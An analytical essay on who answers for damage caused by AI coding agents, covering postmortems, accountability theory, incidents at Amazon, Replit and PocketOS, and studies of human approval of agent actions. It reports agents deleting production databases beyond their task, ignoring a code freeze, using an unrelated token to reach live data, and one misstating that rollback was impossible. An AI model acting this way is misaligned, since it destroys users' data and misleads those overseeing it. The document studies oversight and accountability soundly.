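# Who answers for an AI agent's action in a postmortem: human oversight, audit logs and accountability

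## What is a postmortem, and what does it mean to answer for an action?

A postmortem, or post-incident review, is a software organisation's written review of a failure in its systems, such as a website outage or data loss. It records what happened and what the organisation will change. Until recently, these failures usually involved something a person did, like typing a command or releasing faulty code. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer, with little or no human input at each step. When an agent causes the damage, no person took the action directly, but managers and customers still want somebody to account for it.

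Suppose a small company runs appointment bookings for 300 dental clinics. One of its engineers wants to clear out old test databases to save on storage costs, and gives the job to an AI agent. The agent works through her account, so it has the same access she does. It lists eleven databases to delete, and a colleague approves the list in a chat window. The eleventh, "bookings-old", is the database the clinics use every day. Its name is left over from an unfinished move between systems. At 14:12 the agent deletes it and the clinics' calendars go blank. By evening the company has restored the previous night's copy, but about 4,000 appointments the clinics entered that day are gone. The engineer asks the agent why it deleted the database. It replies that it took the database for a disused copy because of the name, and that it should have checked.

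Software engineers call the live systems and data that customers depend on "production", to distinguish them from test copies. The engineer and her colleague are the agent's operators, a term that covers anyone who starts, supervises or approves an agent's work. The access rights that the agent used on the engineer's behalf are delegated credentials. Two records survive from the afternoon, the audit log and the reasoning trace. The audit log lists which account did what to which system, and when. Its entry for 14:12 shows the engineer's account because the agent had none of its own. The reasoning trace is the text that the model wrote while working towards the deletion. The reply it gave her later is an after-the-fact explanation, which may or may not match the trace.

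Five parties could have to explain the loss. The engineer started the agent, and her colleague approved the list. A manager set the policy that let agents use engineers' accounts in production. A vendor sold the company the agent, and a model developer trained the AI model the vendor built it on.

### What goes into a postmortem

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the first edition of the company's book on running large systems, describes a written record of the incident, its impact, the steps people took to resolve it, its causes and the follow-up actions. The chapter advises teams to settle in advance which events require one, and "data loss of any kind" is on Google's own list. The booking company's postmortem might look like this:

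| Part | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Summary | An AI agent that was clearing out test databases deleted the live bookings database. |
| Impact | 300 clinics had no calendar for five hours and lost about 4,000 appointments for good. |
| Timeline | 13:40, engineer starts agent. 14:05, colleague approves list. 14:12, agent deletes "bookings-old". 14:20, first clinic telephones. 19:12, calendars return. |
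| Contributing factors | The database had a misleading name. The engineer's everyday account could delete production data. The approval message showed names and nothing about contents. Backups ran once a day. |
| Actions, with owners | Remove deletion rights from everyday accounts (head of infrastructure). Back up every hour (database engineer). |

A contributing factor is one of several conditions that together produced an incident. Google's *Example Postmortem* describes an imaginary Shakespeare search service that fails for 66 minutes because a newly discovered sonnet brings a rush of visitors and the software leaks a little of its computing resources whenever a search term is missing from the collection. On a normal day, nobody would notice the leak. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) devotes a chapter to major outages in which no single component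 fails. Many engineers still speak of "the root cause". J. Paul Reed, in *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill*, observed twelve engineers at one company for three months and found that developers used the phrase twice as often as security engineers, who used it twice as often as operations engineers.

Google's companion workbook, in a second chapter called *Postmortem Culture*, describes a real case that resembles the invented one, with ordinary automation in place of an AI agent. Engineers were retiring a rack of servers, and the program that does this wiped the disks but failed at a later step, so they ran it again. This time its list of machines to wipe came back empty. A bug made the software treat an empty list as "no filter", and within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type in the world. Few users noticed, because other data centres had spare capacity. The chapter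 compares two postmortems of this event. The bad one holds a single engineer solely responsible, proposes making people less prone to error, and comes out four months late. The good one appears within a week of the incident's close, blames no individual or team, and gives every action an owner, a priority and a verifiable end state. These owners are responsible for the repairs, so a postmortem can name an owner for each follow-up task without settling who was at fault.

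People outside the team that had the accident also read the postmortem. At Google, a group of senior engineers checks the draft before it goes to the larger engineering organisation, and the workbook recommends opening the document to everyone in the company by default, and perhaps to customers. At the software firm Atlassian, *How to run a blameless postmortem* puts a division-level head of engineering in charge of reviewing the conclusions and ranking the actions. It also suggests inviting people from security, legal or compliance. In Reed's study, operations engineers searched old postmortems for trends, while security engineers used them to decide what to work on next. In an industry survey that Reed drew on, 91% of respondents said the core purpose of a postmortem was to collect and record the fixes.

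Many of these firms write the document "blamelessly", which means they look for the conditions that made an action seem reasonable at the time and do not punish the person who took it. Google adds the working assumption that everyone involved meant well and acted correctly on the information they had, and it traces the practice to healthcare and avionics. The usual reason for the practice is that people who expect punishment leave things out. Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, which John Allspaw wrote about the online marketplace where he worked, says engineers should be able to tell colleagues without fear what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected and assumed, and how they understood the sequence of events. Atlassian says a blameless review may identify who made a mistake, and it acknowledges critics who doubt that people can refrain from blaming or who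 fear that accountability suffers.

In his list, Allspaw assumes that the person giving the account is the one who acted. The booking company's engineer can say what she expected of the agent, but not what led to the deletion of "bookings-old", because she learned of it when the phone rang.

### What it takes to be accountable

Answering for an action involves more than describing it. Most recent writing on accountability for AI starts from a definition that Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, worked out for European Union officials. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

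Here the engineer is the actor and the review meeting is the forum. Company policy requires her to attend and answer. She explains that she wanted to cut the storage bill and had given the agent similar jobs before, and she justifies her choice by pointing to the policy that allowed it. The reviewers ask whether she read all eleven names and whether she knew that her everyday account could delete production data. They then reach a judgement, perhaps that most engineers would have done the same. She might lose the right to run agents in production, or her manager might put her in charge of the repair and thank her for it. Bovens counts rewards as consequences, and he includes informal consequences such as the discomfort of having to explain oneself in public.

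Bovens insists on the last element, that the actor could face consequences, even if none follow. Without that possibility, the actor would merely be supplying information. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, says more bluntly that there is no accountability without sanction. For much the same reason, Bovens does not equate accountability with transparency. The booking company could publish its entire audit log, and nobody in particular would have to read it, ask about it or judge anyone by it.

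*LAAF* (2026), a more recent version of the model for applications built on language models, adds an element that matters for agents, the standards against which the forum judges. It holds that the relation exists only if every element is present. If the company never said what an approver of an agent's plan is supposed to check, the meeting can question the colleague who approved the list, but it can judge his conduct only in hindsight.

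Outsiders also have to decide whom to hold to account. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, because so many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider struggles to tell who did what. He describes four ways to deal with it. A forum can treat the organisation itself as the actor, so that the clinics deal with the booking company and leave its internal affairs alone. It can start at the top, where the chief executive answers to the outside world and then questions the manager, who questions the engineer. It can pick any member and hold that person answerable for what the whole organisation did, which Bovens thinks is hard to reconcile with modern moral and legal practice. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which he considers the fairest approach for imposing sanctions. This last approach also requires the most knowledge of what happened, and when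 an agent is involved, that knowledge depends heavily on the records.

There is also more than one forum. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, since each forum wants different information and applies its own criteria. The internal review is meant to prevent a repeat, and at worst it can end in someone's dismissal. A clinic asks where its appointments went and whether to stay. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that people harmed through someone's blameworthy action nearly always have standing to demand an explanation, but *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) notes that those in charge may comply, deflect or refuse. A court asks whether the company broke a legal duty or a contract, and can order it to pay. A regulator asks whether the company followed the rules for its kind of business, and may be able to fine it. If the internal review finds that nobody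 was at fault, that finding does not bind the clinics or the judge.

### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

In everyday speech, "responsible" can mean any of four things, and arguments about agents go wrong when speakers switch between them. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, follows a classic taxonomy of these senses by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. It points out that causing a harm is generally necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, and that a party can be held vicariously responsible for something it did not cause. At the booking company, a different party might be responsible in each of the four senses.

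Something causes an outcome if it is part of what brought it about. The agent's command and the misleading name both caused the loss.

A person is blamed when others judge them to be at fault. Colleagues who say the approver should have read the eleventh line are blaming the approver, rightly or wrongly.

Someone who is accountable owes another person an explanation, which that person will judge and may follow with consequences. The manager did nothing that afternoon, but he still has to justify to the chief executive the policy that let agents act freely on production systems.

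Being liable means having a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. The company may owe the clinics money under its contracts even if the reviewers find that every employee behaved sensibly.

### Where the agent fits

The agent clearly belongs under the first heading, but explaining itself when the engineer asked also looks like the third. Kun complains that too often people cannot question today's AI, discuss its conduct with it or sanction it. The first two complaints apply less to the booking company's agent, which answers questions readily, though its answers may not be true. The third complaint still applies. The company can switch the agent off, narrow its access or ask the vendor for a new version, and any of these might prevent another deletion, but the agent has no job, money or professional standing to lose, and it owes no one compensation. Porter and colleagues,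 in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), assume that an AI system cannot be morally or legally responsible for anything that happens.

*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) proposes using an AI system's explanations in an audit without treating the system as a person. It calls the system a "proxy actor": auditors treat the reasons it gives as an account of its conduct and use them to trace that conduct back to human choices. The authors trained three small models on examples that break norms of fairness and gave them moral dilemmas. The models' reasons shifted from safety towards self-interest, and a deploying organisation's standing instructions could suppress or produce the shift. The authors concede that researchers dispute whether such reasons reflect what drove the model, but reply that a forum always judges the explanation in front of it and never the hidden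 process. That reply seems to me too quick, since a forum that questions a person can also test the explanation against other evidence and punish a lie.

 

Even on the proxy view, the agent's words trace back to whoever trained the model, whoever wrote its instructions, and whoever gave it an account that could delete production data. In Kun's account, too, the forum puts its questions about an AI to "a responsible party". At the booking company, that means one or more of the five on the original list, but the agent's reply about the misleading name does not settle which.

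## Who was blamed when AI agents damaged live systems?

Blame varied across three incidents in 2025 and 2026. Amazon, which made the agent and employed the engineers running it, blamed a user's access rights. The founders of two much smaller firms blamed the companies that had sold them the tools, and many onlookers blamed the founders.

### Amazon, December 2025 and March 2026

Amazon launched its coding agent Kiro in July 2025 for its own staff and paying customers. In mid-December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division, let Kiro change a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. The newspaper published their account in February 2026, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* gives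 it alongside Amazon's objections.

According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The invented booking company had a similar arrangement, with its agent working through an engineer's account. The AWS engineers let Kiro go ahead and did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon points out that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action. Neither side explains whether somebody approved Kiro's request this time or had turned such requests off, though the answer would greatly affect how much fault the engineer bears.

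In a published reply, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the problem was a role, which is a set of permissions that an account can hold. On this view, an AI tool, an ordinary program or a person typing commands could have done the same damage with that role. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon telling the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". Amazon also disputed the scale, saying that the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. Amazon called the interruption "brief" but gave no duration, so its reply doesn't contradict the 13-hour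 figure.

The newspaper's sources also described a second outage, involving another Amazon assistant, Amazon Q Developer. In its reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire, more narrowly, that the event took place elsewhere within Amazon. The company had already told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error, not AI error", a line that Landymore quotes with some scorn in *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*. Both sides accept that something happened but disagree about which part of Amazon it happened in and what caused it.

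After the December incident, AWS made peer review by a second engineer mandatory for production access and added staff training. The Decoder thinks these measures are hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem was simply user error, but peer review is a standard remedy for human mistakes, and AWS would presumably have wanted it if an engineer had deleted the environment by hand. The new rule does suggest that the error was not one user's alone. Somebody at AWS had left open a route to production that needed no second person, and the engineer who used it may have had no say in that.

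Gizmodo objects more convincingly that no person made the mistake, even though a person could have. Overly broad permissions make a deletion possible, but if the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro chose deletion over other available ways of fixing the problem. Its paying customers would want to know whether it tends to make such choices. Amazon, as GeekWire points out, has a commercial reason to dislike any story in which its AI tools cause outages.

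By March 2026 Amazon was defending itself again, after its retail website had suffered four high-severity incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure in which shoppers could not check out or see prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a report by the Financial Times, which saw two versions of a document that staff prepared for a meeting on the outages. An early version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents going back months, but the newspaper reported that this reference was deleted before the meeting. Tom's Hardware adds that the notes had listed the use of generative AI tools without fully established safeguards among the contributing factors.

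Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. (Roytburg quotes the statement with "an agent" where Amazon's page has "an AI tool".) The tool only gave advice and a person took the action, so "user error" describes this incident better than it did the December outage. Amazon wrote that the cause was "unrelated to AI", but its own explanation includes a stale wiki, a tool that drew a wrong conclusion from it, an engineer who believed the tool, and systems that let the error "have broader impact than it should have". A postmortem of the kind Google recommends would list all of these as contributing factors and examine why the advice looked credible.

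### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He described what he wanted in ordinary language and left the agent to write the software, a practice called "vibe coding". On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. SFist (2025) reproduces his X post about the deletion, dated 18 July.

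At the time, Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and real use, so the agent could reach the live data. Nobody had approved the deletion. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. Tom's Hardware quotes one directive as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." These instructions existed only in the chat, and SaaStr complains that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze.

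Lemkin blamed the vendor, Replit. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), he accepted that Replit had flaws, as all tools do, but asked how anyone could use it in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund. Within days Replit began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, and Masad promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, the company later made the separation standard for all new apps.

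Lemkin had not misconfigured anything. Replit's standard setup used the same database for development and production, and Replit was selling to people who could not be expected to check for that. Masad could still have called this user error, since Lemkin had chosen to let an agent work on an app with live data. In its account, SaaStr asked "Our fault?" and answered that it had never imagined the two databases would be the same.

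The Stack was less forgiving than Masad. It questioned whether Lemkin was gullible or fishing for attention, and thought "production" was a grand word for a hastily built pet project. It also noted that he had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Its most concrete charge was that he had not read the manual. Lemkin believed the agent when it told him he could not roll the app back, although Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered the database too. He later recovered the data himself. The charge is fair, but reading the guide would have saved him a fright after the deletion, not stopped the agent from causing it. He conceded roughly this to Fortune, saying that the same things would have happened but that next time he would challenge what the agent told him.

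### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a widely used coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database with a single command in nine seconds. The company's founder described the deletion the next day in a post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

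The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the system, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. To do this, it used a token, which works like a password for programs, that it found in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token so that PocketOS could add and remove web domains, and he says he did not know that it also allowed deletion of production data. He had not requested or approved a deletion. Railway's API, which lets programs send it commands, carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation.

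The next morning people came to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

He called the incident "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". He wrote that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive actions, but that a member of its team had acknowledged in December 2025 a critical bug in the mode meant to stop agents from changing anything until a user approves. He criticised Railway for the token's hidden powers, for not requiring confirmation and for keeping backups on the same volume as the original data. He left the question of Anthropic's share of the blame for later, and he emphasised a written "confession" that the agent produced when he asked it why it had acted as it did. He said only one thing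 about his own company, which was that it would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

Railway's reply, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, begins with a defence much like Amazon's. The request carried a valid token, so the API executed it as it would have executed a command from a person or a script. Abdelwahab then concedes that the token had the widest access Railway offers, to everything in the customer's account. Narrower tokens existed, down to a single project and environment, but Railway's process for creating tokens "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website also had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while those who used the API could not undo it. Railway has since added an undo period to the API.

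Accounts differ on how much data came back. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, which left out everything since then. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* includes his 27 April message saying that Railway has recovered the data, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again "with all their data". But The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained. That article may describe the situation before Railway's recovery, since the gap matches the one in Crane's first post and nothing in his later message suggests that months were still missing. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a public statement when those two outlets wrote.

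Many readers blamed Crane. One commenter at Tom's Hardware asked why anyone would let an agent run a delete command, and another asked why he had used it on a live system. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the loss partly to "a decision to give an artificial intelligence agent access to production code". If Crane's account is accurate, nobody made that decision. He had set the agent to work on a test copy, and it reached production using a token that was meant for another purpose and that he had left accessible. Leaving the token there may still have been careless, but it is a different mistake with a different remedy.

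### The moral crumple zone

Landymore complains that when AI goes wrong at Amazon, the fault will always be the employee's, never the AI's or that of "the bosses pushing it". The anthropologist Madeleine Elish made a more careful version of this argument in *Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 article published years before coding agents existed. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that people who operate automated systems can end up protecting the technology in the same way. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control over it, and the reputation of the machine and its makers survives.

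One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there believed a valve had closed when it was stuck open, because a light on the control panel showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. What followed could be called operator error, but the panel had also misled the operators.

The case people now cite most often is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driving seat to watch the road and take over if the car went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but does not prosecute anyone, published its findings in 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification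 of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

The board nonetheless found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of its drivers, its failure to deal with their growing complacency, Herzberg's crossing where she did, and Arizona's thin oversight of such tests. The investigators found that Uber could have used recordings to check on its drivers but rarely did.

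Of these parties, only Vasquez was criminally charged. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and three years later she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The Tempe crash does not fit Elish's term neatly, because the term applies to people with little control and Vasquez could have put the phone down. On the board's findings, both she and Uber were at fault. Uber had given one person the long, dull job of watching a machine and then hardly checked whether she was doing it. The consequences were unequal, since a prosecutor charged Vasquez but nobody at Uber.

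In its reply about the December outage, Amazon likewise blamed the person using the machine it had made. It is unknown whether the engineer had as little control as Elish's term requires, and that depends partly on whether approving an agent's work gives a person real control over it. The idea fits the Replit and PocketOS incidents badly, because the vendors took a good part of the blame. The people closest to those incidents, Lemkin and Crane, owned their companies and could tell their side of the story to a large audience. An AWS engineer who wrote a thread like Crane's about Amazon would be risking a job. The engineer was in the weakest position to reply, which may explain why the engineer's mistake became the official explanation. This is a guess based on only three incidents, all of them famous because somebody was angry enough to go public or talk to a reporter.

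### How onlookers divide the blame

Because there are few real incidents to study, experiments are useful: researchers can invent an accident and change one detail at a time. The best known is *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), by Edmond Awad and colleagues. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while control was shared between a main driver and a second driver who could override the first. The researchers varied whether each driver was a human or a machine, and who made a mistake. In some versions, the second driver wrongly took over from a main driver who was steering safely. In others, both drivers erred, because the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in.

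When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When both made mistakes, participants reduced the machine's share of the blame. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore blame faulty automation too little, and suggested setting safety standards for such cars through legislation instead.

If the result carries over to coding agents, it helps explain why many readers blamed Crane when both he and the agent had plainly done something wrong. It would also give a company good reason to establish early that a user made an error, because onlookers may then pay less attention to the machine's error. But the researchers told everyone in the experiment who had erred, while in a real incident people usually argue about that.

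Other experiments found the opposite, or at least show that people's judgements depend on what they are comparing. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado asked participants about mistakes by an automated car and by a human driver in the same circumstances. Participants blamed the automated car more, even when the circumstances were hard. The two results can both be right, perhaps because this study included no careless person who could share the blame with the machine.

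In *Psychological consequences of legal responsibility misattribution associated with automated vehicles*, also from 2021, Peng Liu and colleagues described a crash to 1,524 people. It was modelled on Uber's crash in Tempe, with a distracted driver and a malfunctioning car. Slightly more than half thought the driver should bear all or most of the liability. The participants therefore leaned towards blaming the human, but much less heavily than the Arizona courts did in their treatment of Vasquez.

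Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) reports three studies in which people who saw an AI system as having a more humanlike mind were more willing to blame it for wrongdoing. Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked", and he and much of the press repeated the word. That language may have shifted some blame from the design of Replit's databases to the agent, which cannot act on it.

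Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested a situation closer to that of the engineer and the outdated wiki, though in medicine. In a 2025 study of AI and the perceived legal liability of radiologists, they asked 1,334 American adults to judge a hypothetical lawsuit against a doctor who had missed something on a scan. In the version about a brain bleed, 73% sided with the patient when an AI tool had spotted the bleed and the doctor had not. When the tool had also missed it, 50% sided with the patient, which was not reliably lower than when the doctor had used no AI. An engineer who follows an AI tool's bad advice should therefore probably not expect much leniency.

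None of these experiments used a coding agent or an engineer's postmortem, and a colleague who could be in the same position next might well judge differently from a stranger reading about a car. But the experiments do rule out the idea that people always blame the human. Onlookers seem to look for a mistake and blame the human or machine that made it, and they seem to blame the machine less when a human also made a mistake.

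### What "user error" leaves out

Amazon blamed the December incident on "user error", which it described as a misconfigured role, without making clear whether the "user" was whoever used the role or whoever configured it. These are often different people, since in a large company an administrator or another team commonly configures roles. If Amazon means whoever set up the permissions, the engineer who started Kiro may have done nothing unusual.

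The phrase also leaves out the decisions that managers made beforehand. They let AI tools at AWS inherit an operator's permissions and allowed these changes to go ahead without the usual second approval. According to Engadget, Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and were tracking how many staff used it. Before the environment was lost, an engineer working towards that goal with the permissions the company provided was doing more or less what the company wanted.

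Still, there is a serious case that Amazon was right to blame human error. Nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will choose sensibly every time, and engineers who use agents know it. Crane himself describes the written rules in an agent's instructions as "advisory, not enforcing", and Lemkin's eleven warnings support the same point. If engineers cannot rely on instructions, the dependable safeguard is to limit what the agent can do, and only people can set that limit. A narrower role would have protected Cost Explorer against Kiro, a faulty script or a careless human, and nobody would have needed to understand why Kiro chose as it did. On this argument, the mistake is giving an agent broad permissions, and whatever the agent then does with them is a foreseeable result. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable" and that the engineers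 had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. That remark supports a charge of human error as well as it supports Amazon's critics, who quote it against the company.

The argument supports blaming the permissions. It doesn't support Amazon's claim that the cause was "not AI", because broad permissions are dangerous when an agent may do something no one asked for. It also doesn't show that the engineer alone was to blame. If a senior employee could foresee the outage, so could the people who decided what Kiro could access and who had to approve its work, and they had more time to think about it than the engineer did.

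## Could the person in charge have stopped the agent?

Before people blame someone for an outcome, they usually want to know whether that person had control over what happened and knew enough to see it coming. The philosopher Matthias makes a similar argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), where a person is responsible only if he knows the particular facts surrounding his action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. Human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person watch, approve, correct or stop an automated system. It exists to secure both conditions when a machine does the work.

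At the invented booking company, the colleague who approved the agent's list seems to have had control, because he could have refused at 14:05 and the agent deleted nothing until 14:12. It is harder to say whether he had enough knowledge. The approval message showed him only the databases' names, though he could have opened each one or checked which ones the clinics' calendars were using. Whether it is fair to expect that of him depends on how many such lists he sees in a week and how often one has turned out to be wrong.

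### The hardest interventions and the least practice

Psychologists studied this problem in factories and cockpits long before AI agents were in use. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than normal running because something unusual has happened, but the operator's skills fade when the machine does the everyday work that would have kept them in practice. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks the understanding of the system's current state that comes from running it by hand over a shift.

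Watching the system is no easier. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And if a computer decides faster than a person can, and from more information, the operator cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator.

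An engineer who clears out old databases by hand learns over the years which database names are misleading. Once an agent does this work, she no longer adds to that knowledge, and new colleagues don't get the chance to acquire it. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, so how quickly software engineers lose this kind of knowledge is an open question.

Some evidence suggests that people in software still get the difficult part of the job. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) searched the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 public incident reports, for terms such as "load balancer", "self-healing" and "retry storm", then cut the 459 results to 189 after a first round of coding. People had to intervene to resolve 75% of the incidents involving automation. These were mostly failures of ordinary automation, and Nash's slides don't explain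 why 270 reports were dropped or what counted as intervening. Companies also seldom publish a report about a fault that the software repaired by itself, which raises the percentage. The figure therefore doesn't show how often automation needs human help, but it does suggest that when automation is involved in a failure bad enough to write about, a person usually has to intervene.

A person with the time and skill to check a machine may also accept its output without enough checking, because the machine is usually right. Psychologists call this automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The students with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its recommendations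 even when these contradicted their training and accurate instruments. The booking company's approver was at risk of both mistakes. The agent had not flagged "bookings-old" as in use, so nothing prompted him to look, and it had put the name on a list of test databases, which amounted to a recommendation.

### When approval becomes routine

Many coding agents stop before a risky action, show the user the command they plan to run and wait for approval. Users of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic gives no sample size or period for that figure. An earlier Anthropic figure, discussed in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, was 93%.

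Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that 62% had at some point used a mode that skips the permission checks or told the program to stop asking about a common type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. As of June, almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

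People also loosen their supervision as they gain experience. Anthropic's February 2026 study of its users, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, looked at people who had signed up since 19 September 2025. New users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. The share rose to more than 40% among experienced users, meaning those with roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic suggests that trust builds gradually, but adds that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have changed the setting to suit a preference they already had (reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026). Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They still supervised the agent, but did so more by watching and interrupting,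 which Bainbridge thought people do badly.

The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that anyone was careless, because most commands are harmless. If one in 2,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.95% of all commands.

An experiment that Anthropic describes in the same article provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of a single permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

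The experiment also tested the same commands in auto mode, where an automated check takes the user's place. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped six that auto mode had let through so, by subtraction, 110 got past both.

Anthropic was comparing its own product with the practice it replaces, and the testers had nothing to lose because they were working in a test environment, not on their own code. An engineer with customers waiting might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated also tend to take more care, and these testers still missed six of every seven dangerous commands. The company's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked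 for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users doing riskier work may prefer to approve each step, which could explain some of the difference.

In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for manual approval if it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can make no progress. A user who may have approved nothing for hours then starts getting prompts in a session where something is going wrong, much like the plant operators Bainbridge described, who had to take over when automation failed.

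### One harmful request in 2,000

To see how routine approval affects a person's record, suppose an engineer is asked to approve 50 requests a day, and one request in 2,000 is harmful. She reads one request in ten closely, and when she does, she always spots any harm.

A harmful request then arrives every 40 working days on average, and she approves it nine times in ten. Over a year of 250 working days, she handles 12,500 requests, about six of them harmful, and approves five or six of those. Her chance of finishing the year without approving any harmful request is well under 1%. The log shows human approval for every command that ran. If one of those commands deletes a production database, her manager can point to the line with her name on it, but the line doesn't record whether she had read the request.

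She could read all 50. At two minutes each, that would take an hour and forty minutes a day, and on 39 days out of 40 she would find nothing. Matthias anticipated this difficulty in a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer. A human expert could be required to verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, he wrote, but if an expert were available for every machine, nobody would need the machine. His argument is too strong for coding agents, because checking a command is often much quicker than working out which command to run. But a company that adopted an agent to save time is unlikely to want an engineer to spend a fifth of her day checking it.

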